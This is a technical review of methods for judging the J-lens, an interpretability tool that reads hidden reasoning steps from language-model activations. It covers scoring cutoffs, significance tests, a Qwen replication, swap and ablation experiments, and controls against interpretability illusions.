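Most of the J-lens's lead over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later positions. In his commentary on the paper, Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the activation's own position beat the logit lens only mildly. His example is a sentence about Michael Jordan. At the word "Jordan" the model already looks up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that only considers the next word is therefore less likely to rank it highly.

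The score may not capture a second advantage, which appears in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found by inspection that even the own-position version gives better readings than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as the late middle of the network. Nanda suggests that the test misses this because the concept is usually still present in later layers, where the logit lens works well. A researcher who cares about earlier layers should also record the first layer at which each lens puts the concept in its top ten.

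The number of texts used for fitting mattered little. Gurnee and colleagues varied it from one to 1,000, and the J-lens already beat both baselines with only ten texts of 128 tokens. More texts brought modest gains. The J-lens's advantage therefore doesn't depend on unusually heavy fitting, and it is practical for other groups to repeat the test on large open models.

### How many prompts are enough

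A lead on this test means little without the number of prompts. Suppose a researcher runs two lenses on 100 prompts and counts how often each lens ranks the hidden concept in its top ten. The first lens does so on 62 prompts and the second on 54. Both succeed on 47 prompts, only the first on 15, only the second on 7, and neither on 31.

Only the 22 prompts on which the lenses differ count. An exact paired test calculates how often 22 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 7, in either direction:

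p = 2 × [C(22,15) + C(22,16) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 × 280,600 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.13

A lead of eight points on 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence. With 200 prompts and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 14 and p would be about 0.02. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If 20 of the 100 prompts have "France" as their hidden step, a lens that happens to read "France" well gets 20 successes that are not independent.

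### What the test takes for granted

Gurnee and colleagues invented the J-lens and also wrote the prompts used to test it. This can unintentionally favor the J-lens, because someone who has spent months looking at its readings knows what kind of prompt gives a clear one and will tend to write more prompts like that. They have released the raw prompts, so others can inspect them and run other lenses on them, but results on these prompts don't show how the lenses would do on prompts that someone else wrote.

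One remedy is to use questions written before the lens existed. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) took most of its questions from TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 two-step statements, and kept only those where the model could complete the first step, the second step and the whole statement. The four open models tested passed this check on 3.2 to 9.2 percent of the statements, so most ready-made questions are unusable on small models. Whoever filters the questions still has some influence over the result, but much less than someone who writes them.

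Restricting the test to single-token concepts makes it easier. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, observe that a word usually has its own token because it is common, so a test with only such words favours well-known people and places. Ni and Zou loosened the restriction by looking up the first token of each main word in a name and taking the best rank. This allows longer names, though reading them in full requires other methods. Because many words can share a first token, the approach is only safe if the researcher scores a comparison name in the same way.

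Counting a concept as found at any layer gives a lens many opportunities to find it by chance. Suppose a lens ranks 50,000 tokens randomly at each of 25 layers, the number of layers for which Gurnee and colleagues report results. A given word would reach the top 1,000 at some layer about 40 percent of the time. The area score handles this well because most of those lucky ranks are in the hundreds, so the random lens would score only about 0.06.

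The last few layers are a bigger problem because all the lenses give nearly the model's own output there. A model that is about to output "red" may well rank "Mars" 50th as the next word. If so, every lens that includes those layers scores at least 0.43 on that prompt, even if it detects no hidden step. This raises all the scores and makes the differences between lenses look smaller than they are. Researchers can leave out the last layers, or score the model's output as if it were another lens and see how much the real lenses improve on it.

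Finally, the model may not take the step that the researcher expects. *JLence*, an online reproduction of the J-lens work on four small open models, includes a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The expected steps are from the tower to France, then to Paris. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" in second to fourth place. *JLence* presents this as two-step reasoning in progress.

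But the Eiffel Tower and Paris appear together in many texts, so the model could go straight from the tower to Paris, and "France" could be a by-product. "Paris" is also the answer, so finding it early doesn't reveal a hidden step. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fits the expected route better: "France" came first at layer 6, and "Paris" was near the top from layers 7 to 13. One prompt can't establish which route a model takes, and neither can a correct answer, because both routes produce "Paris". Questions about less famous landmarks would be better, since the model is less likely to have memorised the direct link.

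### A replication on Qwen

Nanda's commentary, in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, includes the most informative outside test of these results so far. Anthropic invited the commentary and gave him an advance draft of the paper. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, ran this replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the J-lens from 25 texts of 128 tokens each, skipping the first four tokens, where activations were unusually large.

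They changed much of the test and had to write new prompts suited to what Qwen can do. Besides the logit lens, their baselines included looking up the Chinese word for the hidden concept and looking up the answer. Looking up the answer is a useful baseline because it shows whether a lens that seems to find hidden steps is mostly predicting the output.

They also replaced the area score with the harmonic mean of the ranks, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/rank. The harmonic mean depends almost entirely on the concepts ranked near the top. For lens A above, it is about 3.1. If A's third rank fell from 30 to 300, the harmonic mean would only worsen to 3.2, while the area score would drop from 0.58 to 0.49. A lens that ranks a few concepts near the top can thus score very well on the new measure even if it ranks the rest far down.

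| Prompt set | J-lens lead over the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5 | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Substantial | Replicated |
| Typos | Substantial | Replicated |
| Associations | Modest | Scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Multi-hop facts | Modest | Unclear |
| Poetry | Substantial | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | Failed |

Nanda counts associations as a success because the prompts allowed only one correct word when several would have been reasonable, and because relevant words ranked much higher than others in the examples he inspected. He may well be right, but he made that judgement after seeing the scores. It would be more convincing to rescore the same readings against a list of acceptable words written by someone who hasn't seen the readings.

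The evidence from multi-hop facts is unclear because swapping the answer inside the model always worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are already closely related in the model.

Nanda suggests that the lens failed on poetry and arithmetic because his team made a mistake or because Qwen is less capable than Sonnet 4.5. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested, and if every failure on an open model can be attributed to the model being weaker, none would count as evidence against the J-lens. Arithmetic is easier to check. If Qwen gets the sums right without writing out the steps, it must be computing something along the way, and a trained probe could look for the intermediate values. Tokenization could also explain the arithmetic failure. Nanda mentions elsewhere that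 many models split numbers into single digits, so an intermediate value of 22 would have no token of its own.

Even the multilingual result needs a further control. Nanda warns, in discussing why models seem to represent concepts in English, that English words may simply have longer directions in the unembedding, which would make their scores vary more and put them at the top of lists more often. If the hidden concept is an English word, this effect could explain some of the success on this set. Checking how often an unrelated English word ranks as highly would show how much of the success comes from this effect.

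The replication supports a narrower claim than the original results do. The J-lens can find some kinds of hidden concept in a second model, with new prompts and very little fitting data. But it failed on two of the four sets where it had led substantially on Sonnet 4.5, and nobody knows why. Nanda finds the original comparison persuasive and would use the J-lens rather than the logit lens, partly because it takes little compute.

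### When the cutoff decides the winner

Most later studies use a single cutoff instead of an area, and their results can depend heavily on that cutoff. Davide and Collovà gave prompts containing a false claim, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France", to Minerva-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. When the model went along with the falsehood, they checked whether the true word, here "Paris", was among the lens's top ten tokens between 61 and 94 percent of the network's depth.

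The J-lens ranked the true word in the top ten in 25 of 29 cases, and the logit lens did so in 21. In the four cases that only the J-lens found, it ranked the true word 8th or 9th, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st. With a cutoff of 25, the logit lens would have found all four as well. These cases give the J-lens a lead of 14 percentage points at a cutoff of ten, but they would add less than 0.02 to its lead in the area score with k up to 1,000.

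Davide and Collovà say that a split of 4 to 0 is not significant (p = 0.125). They find it encouraging that the J-lens was ahead by two to four cases in every band of depth, but the bands aren't independent, because the same 29 cases appear in all of them. In the first third of the network, the J-lens alone found the true word in six cases and the logit lens alone in four, a difference they attribute to noise.

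Their lens comparison also lacks a control. They counted false alarms for a trained probe but not for the lenses. The probe wrongly flagged 5 of 20 prompts that contained no falsehood, and it found the true word in only 14 of the 29 cases in the same layers. At an early layer, the J-lens listed several other painters on a question about the Mona Lisa. If other painters' names reach the top ten as often as Leonardo's, finding his name there shows only that the lens picked up the topic.

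Ni and Zou built such a control into their score. A model first completes a statement about, say, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Several scripted speakers then give the same wrong answer, and the model answers again. If it switches to the wrong answer, Ni and Zou check whether the hidden step, "Spain", is still among the lens's top 100 tokens. They do the same for a control, such as another country that appears nowhere in the conversation, and subtract the control's rate from the hidden step's rate. If "Spain" were in the top 100 in 60 percent of the readings and the control in 5 percent, the score would be 0.55.

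They average over a band of layers instead of accepting a hit at any layer, so a word that appears at only one of eight layers counts as an eighth of a hit. They chose each model's band using one set of facts and recorded it before collecting data on a second set, which shared no hidden steps with the first. This pre-registration prevents researchers from picking the layers that give the best result. The scores below are for models that gave in to three speakers. The last column compares the lenses without a cutoff, by how far each ranks the hidden step above the control.

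| Model | J-lens | Logit lens | J-lens lead without a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.24 | 0.05 | No, slightly behind |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | No difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.00 | Yes |

With a cutoff of 100, the J-lens appears to beat the logit lens easily on three models. Without a cutoff, its lead disappears on two of the three. On those two models, the logit lens also ranks "Spain" well above the control, but usually outside the top 100. With a cutoff of ten, the J-lens scores 0.12 on Qwen3.5-4B and zero on the other three models.

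Pre-registration also doesn't make the choice of layers neutral. Ni and Zou disclose that, for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, their rule selected layers where the J-lens had already beaten the logit lens by at least 0.25 on the first set of facts. Their original rule would have selected only layer 62 of 64 for Qwen3.6-27B. The J-lens scored 0.73 there, much higher than in the chosen band, but its lead over the logit lens was only 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero.

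Gemma gives the fairest comparison because the rule for its layers did not depend on the logit lens. When Gemma answered alone, the condition closest to an ordinary hidden-step test, the J-lens scored 0.82 and the logit lens 0.78. The scores differed clearly only after Gemma gave in. The J-lens's advantage may therefore be greatest when the hidden step is faint, though one model is weak evidence.

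The 54 usable cases in which Qwen3.5-4B gave in had only 18 different hidden steps among them. When Ni and Zou allowed for this, the 95 percent interval for the model's score widened from 0.78–0.92 to 0.67–0.92. They also tested what happened when they told the models which answer to give. In three of the four models, the score for the hidden step was between 0.48 and 0.79 when the models answered alone, and fell to 0.04 or below when they were told the answer. The question was still in the text, but the models no longer needed to work it out. A low score can therefore mean that the model skipped the step rather than that the lens missed it.

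A test that drops the cutoff and compares just two words can count a success even when both words rank far down the list. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure to study how models develop during training. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, it checks only whether "are" scores higher than "is". Guessing gives 50 percent, and no other token in the vocabulary affects the result. If "are" ranks 4,000th and "is" ranks 4,001st, the prompt counts as a success, although nobody reading the top of the list would see either word. A lens could therefore score 100 percent on "Mars" against "Saturn" without ever showing "Mars" to its user.

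The two-word score also depends on the unembedding, so it can change even when the activation doesn't. In a test by He and colleagues on activations from an early stage of Pythia-1B's training, the correct verb scored higher 80 percent of the time with the unembedding from that same stage and 92.5 percent of the time with the one from the end of training. This makes it hard to compare a lens's scores across models or stages of training. It doesn't bias a comparison between two lenses applied to one finished model, because they share the same unembedding.

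The right measure depends on the claim. If the claim is that the J-lens shows investigators hidden steps that the logit lens doesn't, the step has to be near the top of the list, so the area score or a small k is appropriate. If the claim is only that the lens separates the right step from a wrong one, comparing their ranks is enough. In the layers that Ni and Zou chose for Qwen3.6-27B, both lenses separate the two about equally well. The J-lens puts the right step in the top 100 more often than the logit lens does, but its score is zero with a cutoff of ten, so the first claim holds there only for an investigator willing to read a long list.

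## Testing whether the model uses what the lens reads

When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a lens may rank "spider" near the top. That is the right hidden step, but the model may still reach its answer, "8", without using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the amount of "spider" in the activation, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes.

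### Readable but unused

Later layers use only some directions in the residual stream. Suppose an activation is (4, 1), where the first number is the amount of "spider", and every later layer uses only the second number. A lens will read "spider" clearly, but setting the 4 to zero won't change the output. This can easily happen in a transformer because content stays in the residual stream until a layer cancels it.

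Content can also affect the output and still be outscored by a competing answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models 500 factual questions each. When a model got the first token of its answer wrong, they looked for the correct token between 40 and 90 percent of the network's depth. They counted it as readable if its best score there beat those of up to eight other answers to the same type of question, such as other birthplaces. The correct token was readable in a substantial share of the failures with all three methods they tried: the logit lens, a fitted map similar to the tuned lens, and a trained probe.

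In such a case, the right city might score 11 at the last layer and the wrong one 12. Ruscio and Thompson raised the right answer's component in the final vector to its median level in the model's successes. In most of the models, this put the right token first in most failures. Most of the full answers still came out wrong. The edit also pushes along the answer's unembedding direction, which raises that token's score by construction. The result therefore shows how far the right answer was from ranking first, but doesn't show whether the model used what the lens found in the middle layers.

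### Ablation, steering and the swap

Each lens has one direction per word, which researchers can use to change an activation as well as to read it. Let v_s be the direction for "spider", the source, and v_t the direction for "ant", the target:

v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h = (3, 0.8, 5)

Ablation removes the activation's component along one direction:

h − ((v_s · h) / (v_s · v_s)) v_s = (0, 0.8, 5)

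The ablation also lowers the dot product with "ant" from 2.44 to 0.64, because the two directions overlap. An ablation therefore rarely removes only one concept.

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction to h. With α = 2, steering towards "ant" gives h + 2v_t = (4.2, 2.4, 5). This removes none of the "spider" component. The researcher also has to choose α, usually by trying several values.

The swap exchanges the amounts of the two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues write it as

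h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

V is the matrix whose columns are v_s and v_t. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ finds the amounts of the two directions that together come closest to h. Here c = (2.4, 1), because 2.4v_s + 1v_t = (3, 0.8, 0). The remaining 5 lies outside the plane of the two directions, so the swap never touches it. The function σ exchanges the two amounts:

σ(c) − c = (1, 2.4) − (2.4, 1) = (−1.4, 1.4)

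V(σ(c) − c) = −1.4(1, 0, 0) + 1.4(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−0.56, 1.12, 0)

h_patched = (2.44, 1.92, 5)

The dot products with h, 3 for "spider" and 2.44 for "ant", would have been the wrong amounts to exchange because most of the 2.44 comes from the overlap with "spider".

Swapping the amounts c_s and c_t of two directions v_s and v_t always changes the activation by (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s). If the amounts are equal, the swap does nothing. Gurnee and colleagues also apply the swap at double strength, which changes the example to (1.88, 3.04, 5). The amount of "spider" is then −0.4, so this edit does more than exchange the two amounts.

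Gurnee and colleagues make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers, so the intervention is larger than the formula suggests. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which reruns their tests on models that apply the same layers repeatedly, does the same. Because the J-lens matrix averages over positions, researchers can't tell from the lens alone where to make the edit. A successful swap at every position shows that the concept matters somewhere in the prompt, but doesn't identify which positions matter.

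On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". The swap counts as a success only if the model gives the answer that follows from the new hidden step. If it had replied "ant", the edit would only have made it repeat the word the researchers inserted.

### Comparing the three lenses' directions

Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's direction for the hidden step and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multi-hop questions, ablating the J-lens directions caused roughly twice as much divergence as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. The paper describes the ablation as applying at the readout position in one place and at all positions in another, so anyone who repeats the test will have to choose between them.

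A larger divergence shows that removing the direction changed the output more, but not that the output changed in the way that losing "spider" should change it. The test also favors the J-lens, which picks directions for their effect on the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a token's J-lens vector is the direction in which a small push raises that token's score fastest, averaged over contexts. It would also help to know how much of the activation each ablation removed, since removing a larger component usually causes a larger change.

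The swap comparison is more convincing because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a particular new answer. J-lens swaps produced that answer substantially more often than logit-lens or tuned-lens swaps on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, three Anthropic models of increasing size. On 50 two-step questions, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the J-lens swap succeeded 54 percent of the time on Haiku and 70 percent on both Sonnet and Opus. With so few questions, the 70 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the difference between Haiku and the larger models may be noise.

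The version of the J-lens that is best for reading may not be best for editing. The default J-lens did slightly better than its variants at finding hidden steps, but holding attention fixed while computing the Jacobian could increase the effect of ablations. Nanda, in his commentary in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, expects errors in the J-lens directions to matter more in interventions than in readings. Ablating an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also increases its effect on whatever else the direction contains.

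### Which part of a representation has the effect

These comparisons don't show whether a direction for "soccer" found without any lens would work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the J-lens. They averaged the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

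They tested the parts on prompts that asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The swap replaced the model's choice with an item outside its ten most likely answers, and it succeeded if the new item reached the top five.

| What the swap used | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% |
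| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The J-lens part of the vector affects the model's report far more per unit of length than the remainder, which makes up most of the vector but has almost no effect. The comparison favors the J-lens part because the researchers rescaled every edit to the same size. That part has 6 to 7 percent of the variance but only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it nearly four times relative to the remainder. The result therefore doesn't show how the two parts would compare at their natural sizes.

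The first version also tests naming, which is the task the J-lens picks its directions for. A second version used 90 two-step questions in which the model never states the intermediate step. For each intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues, then again split the average into a J-lens part and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part produced the new answer on 61 percent of questions, about the same as ordinary J-lens swaps, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent.

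The 28 percent success rate might mean that the model also uses the hidden step outside the J-lens directions. To check, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap of the remainder while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, and success fell to 6 percent. Most of the remainder's effect therefore depended on later layers writing the new concept back into the J-lens directions. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the model uses those directions for reasoning as well as for speech.

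### Pushing the answer directly

Even if these numbers are right, the model may not be reasoning from "ant" to "6". The vector for "ant" may already contain a small component of "6", in which case the swap adds the answer directly.

One test is to make the same swap under different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. A vector that only pushed the model towards "Beijing" would not have produced all three answers. Across 16 such question types, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 at double strength. A vector containing some of every fact about China could still pass this test if the question determined which fact the model used. Because "France" was in the prompt, the result is about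 flexible use of a concept, not hidden steps.

Some of their single examples are harder to explain as a direct push towards the output word. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light". A direct push towards "light" might explain the last word, but not why the model also changed "coming" to "morning" to fit it. In another prompt, the model had to choose A or B after being told whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. Swapping the J-lens directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice both ways, although neither word favours A or B by itself. Nanda found this case especially compelling.

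The Qwen replication gives the sceptic more support. Nanda's team measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. On multi-hop facts, the hidden-step swap at first appeared to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer words themselves did strictly better. The hidden-step swap's success on these facts is therefore no evidence that Qwen uses the hidden step, since a weaker answer swap would give the same result. The multilingual swaps did replicate, and Nanda says he cannot explain the association results as a push on the next token. Swaps in the naming task had a weak but positive effect.

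When the model writes a long answer, an edit can also affect its behavior through the text it has already written. If a researcher ablates "fake" and the model then behaves as though a test were real, the ablation may only have stopped it from writing "this looks fake", which would have influenced everything after it. Nanda considers interventions on sampled text less reliable for this reason. Measuring only the next token avoids the problem.

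### When two concepts are related

Nanda blames the Qwen result on pairs like France and Paris, which may be linearly related. Suppose that, in the model's activations,

v_Paris = v_France + v_capital

v_Beijing = v_China + v_capital

Subtracting one equation from the other gives v_Beijing − v_Paris = v_China − v_France. A swap moves the activation along the difference between its two directions, so the country swap and the city swap push it in the same direction. The model could answer a question about champagne without looking anything up, by detecting a general "Frenchness", separately detecting that the answer should be a capital, and adding the two.

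Comparing the two swaps layer by layer can distinguish these accounts. If the model looks up the capital at 70 percent of its depth, swapping the countries should work before that point, and swapping the cities should work after it. If it only adds Frenchness to a request for a capital, the two swaps should work at about the same layers.

On Sonnet 4.5, the hidden-step swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than the answer swap. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both the linear account and the simpler idea that "France" works because its direction is close to that of "Paris". He is probably right for most of these questions. But the comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, and because the figure is a median, the order could have been reversed on some questions. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps were about equally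 effective, as the linear account predicts. The test therefore has to be rerun for every new model and set of questions.

### Damage

An edit may also change the answer just by disrupting the model. The usual control is an edit of equal size in a random direction. In the worked example, the swap moves the activation by a distance of about 1.25, so the control should move it the same distance, at the same layers and positions.

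Random directions are an easy control to beat because they are nearly at right angles to anything the model uses. A J-lens vector for an unrelated word is a harder control because it also has a strong effect on the output. If swapping "spider" for "ant" makes the model answer "6" far more often than an equally large edit with "violin" and "cello" does, general disruption is a poor explanation for the result.

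Gurnee and colleagues used a control of this kind in an experiment on 63 sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. They asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early part of the layers where the J-lens works well left naming almost unchanged, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing an equal amount of another concept from the same category raised these failures only slightly. In later layers, ablating "France" made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. The direction for "France" therefore seems to help the model avoid the answer in the earlier layers and produce it in the later ones, and an ablation across all layers would have mixed the two effects.

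In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification stayed near normal. The edit therefore hadn't broken the model, but damage may impair choosing from a few options less than producing an answer from scratch, so task format could explain some of the difference.

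### Directions that work only under intervention

A direction can pass these controls even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They studied subspace patching, which copies an activation's component along some direction from one prompt to another.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second drives the output but is always zero on these prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Copying only the first number from B to A changes nothing in the output, since later layers ignore it. Copying only the second changes nothing either, since both prompts have a zero there. Now copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

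(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, and the output changes. This happens because the patch has created a route from the concept to the output that the model never used, which makes it look as if the model stores the concept along the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real models, including GPT-2 on a task where it has to work out which person in a sentence receives something.

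*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, published by Wu, Geiger and colleagues in 2024, shows that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also count as illusions under the technical definition. It attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but an illusion is still possible in the two-number example, where the patched activation contains a value that the model never produces by itself.

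The J-lens should be less prone to this than methods that search for the direction that best flips the answer, because its directions come from an average over unrelated text and aren't fitted to the test questions. They could still mix a part that carries the concept with a part that moves the output. Researchers can test for this by editing the parts separately, and by checking whether the edited activation resembles ones that occur naturally. Double-strength swaps are especially suspect because they can leave a negative amount of the source concept.

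### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can also hide a real effect by compensating for what was removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overcompensating for the loss.

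In the worked example, ablating "spider" can lower the score for "8" by less than "spider" contributed to it, partly because of the model's final normalisation. The ablation reduces the vector's length from about 5.89 to 5.06. Rescaling to a fixed length then makes everything that remains about 16 percent larger, including any other evidence for "8", even though no layer has computed anything new.

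Gurnee and colleagues hold an edit in place through a band of layers, which prevents later layers in the band from restoring the concept along the same direction. Those layers could still use a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the activation.

When Nanda's team applied the J-lens to Qwen on ambiguous sentences, the readings included Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence". Steering away from these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, but ablating them had little effect. The ablation may have removed too little of the concept, or other parts of the model may have compensated. Or the steering, which was as strong as it could be while keeping the text coherent, may have caused a change that removing the concept would not. It is therefore unclear whether the model uses these tokens, and the team calls its findings preliminary.

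### What the intervention benchmarks measure

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that compares the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and probes by how well they can change a model's output. The baselines are prompting and steering vectors (directions learned from examples). The paper tests GPT-2 small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

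The lenses had no standard way to turn an edited reading back into an activation, so Bhalla and colleagues added one using a pseudoinverse. They set a chosen token's score to a multiple of the highest score in the reading, then converted the edited reading into an activation. An edit succeeded if the model's text then reflected the chosen topic. Another language model rated whether the text was still coherent and relevant, and the researchers compared methods using edits of equal size.

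On simple, concrete topics, the lenses beat SAEs and probes, and the logit lens generally did best. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that people often label SAE features wrongly and that probes pick up accidental correlations. Success varied between topics and models, and the edits often made the text less coherent, so simple prompting did better overall.

In contrast, Barez and colleagues write that the logit lens and the tuned lens largely lack usefulness for intervention. The disagreement comes partly from the task. The benchmark rewards an edit for making the model talk about Paris, and the last layer turns the logit lens's direction for "Paris" into the word "Paris". An edit along that direction pushes directly on the output, so we would expect it to score well. Strong results on this benchmark are good evidence that a lens can control what a model talks about, but weak evidence that the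 model uses the lens's direction when it reasons. Swaps on two-step questions are a harder test, and the logit lens does worse than the J-lens on them.

Later benchmarks also favour simple methods for control. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that prompting steered Gemma models better than every other method tested, with finetuning second. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts. *MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, bears more directly on whether a model uses what a tool reads, because one part of it tests whether a method can find where a model stores a known intermediate variable. A supervised search for directions did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. The debate over subspace illusions is about this kind of search, so the directions it finds need the checks described above. Both benchmarks predate the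 J-lens, so neither paper tested it.

### What a success or a failure supports

Steering gives the weakest support for a reading. The researcher puts the content in by adding a direction to the activations, so a change in the output shows that later layers can respond to that direction. It doesn't show that the content was already present or that the model normally uses it.

If ablating a direction hurts the model's answer more than the control ablations do, the model uses something along that direction for this task. This supports only part of the strongest sense of "faithful", because the lens's label for it may be wrong, as when a tuned lens reads a "Mars" direction as "red".

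A swap also tests whether the lens's word for the content is right, since the new answer has to fit the new word. It supports the claim that the content was present, because an ordinary swap moves the activation towards the target only if it initially contained more of the source than the target. If a swap produces the implied answer more often than unrelated swaps of equal size, and works at earlier layers than a swap of the answer itself, that is good evidence that the model uses the hidden step on that kind of question.

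A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the lens may have the wrong direction for a concept that the model does represent. For example, the J-lens has no vector for "Tchaikovsky", only for its first fragment. Swapping that fragment for the start of "Beethoven" didn't change the model's answer when it was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. The template lens has directions for whole words, and swapping the full names with it changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

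A swap may also have little effect because the source's direction is only weakly active to begin with. In the test with 192 trials, swaps worked on 42 of 48 country questions but on none of the 48 number questions at normal strength. The J-lens vectors for numbers were also the least active before the edit. The model may handle small numbers without using these directions, or its representation of those numbers may not line up with the number tokens.

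A failed swap is more informative if the same edit works on another task. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from "46" to "65". The same swap didn't move the line breaks when the model continued the text. But number words were missing from the readings during that task, so there was almost nothing to swap, and we can conclude little about whether the count was present in some other form. In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, there was something to swap in both tasks, so the failure to change the continuation is much better evidence that the model wasn't using that direction to write Spanish.

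## Judging readings made of phrases and sentences

The J-lens shows "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot", because it has one direction per token. Computing a Jacobian for a whole word is not easy, because the probability of the second token depends on the first already being in the text. The researcher would have to write the first token into every context before measuring anything.

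Some tools find a direction for a whole word or phrase and score it as a lens scores a token. Others pass the activation to a second language model, which describes it in sentences. Both kinds of reading can hold more content than a list of tokens, but it is harder to tell whether that content came from the activation.

### Directions for whole words

To build the template lens, Gurnee and colleagues took a list of common words and, for each word w, had Claude write short passages that end just before w is due and never contain it. They ran the model under study on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position, which gave a vector μ_w. They then subtracted the average for the other words, μ, and whitened the result:

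t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with variances of 4 and 1, and the centred average for "blackmail" is (2, 1). Ignoring λ, whitening changes this average to (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1). An activation one standard deviation above average on the first coordinate, (2, 0), would score 4 before whitening and 1 after. An activation one standard deviation above average on the second, (0, 1), would score 1 both times. Whitening therefore stops a coordinate from dominating the score just because it varies a lot in every text.

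A result called Stein's lemma connects this recipe to the J-lens. Let g(x) be the probability that the next word is w, given the activation x. If activations follow a bell curve, then

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The left side is the average effect of a small change in the activation on the chance of saying w, which is close to what the J-lens measures. The right side weights activations by g(x), which gives more weight to contexts where w is likely to come next, so the result points in the same direction as the template. The match is approximate because real activations don't follow a bell curve and the next word depends on more than one activation.

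The template lens shares some of the tuned lens's weaknesses, probably in part because every passage stops just before the word, so the template can pick up anything that usually occurs at that point. An activation from a story about threats and secret photographs might score highly on "blackmail" before the model has identified the crime. The researchers also have to list the words in advance. Gurnee and colleagues' examples, such as the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven swap, which worked in both directions, show that the method can work but not how often.

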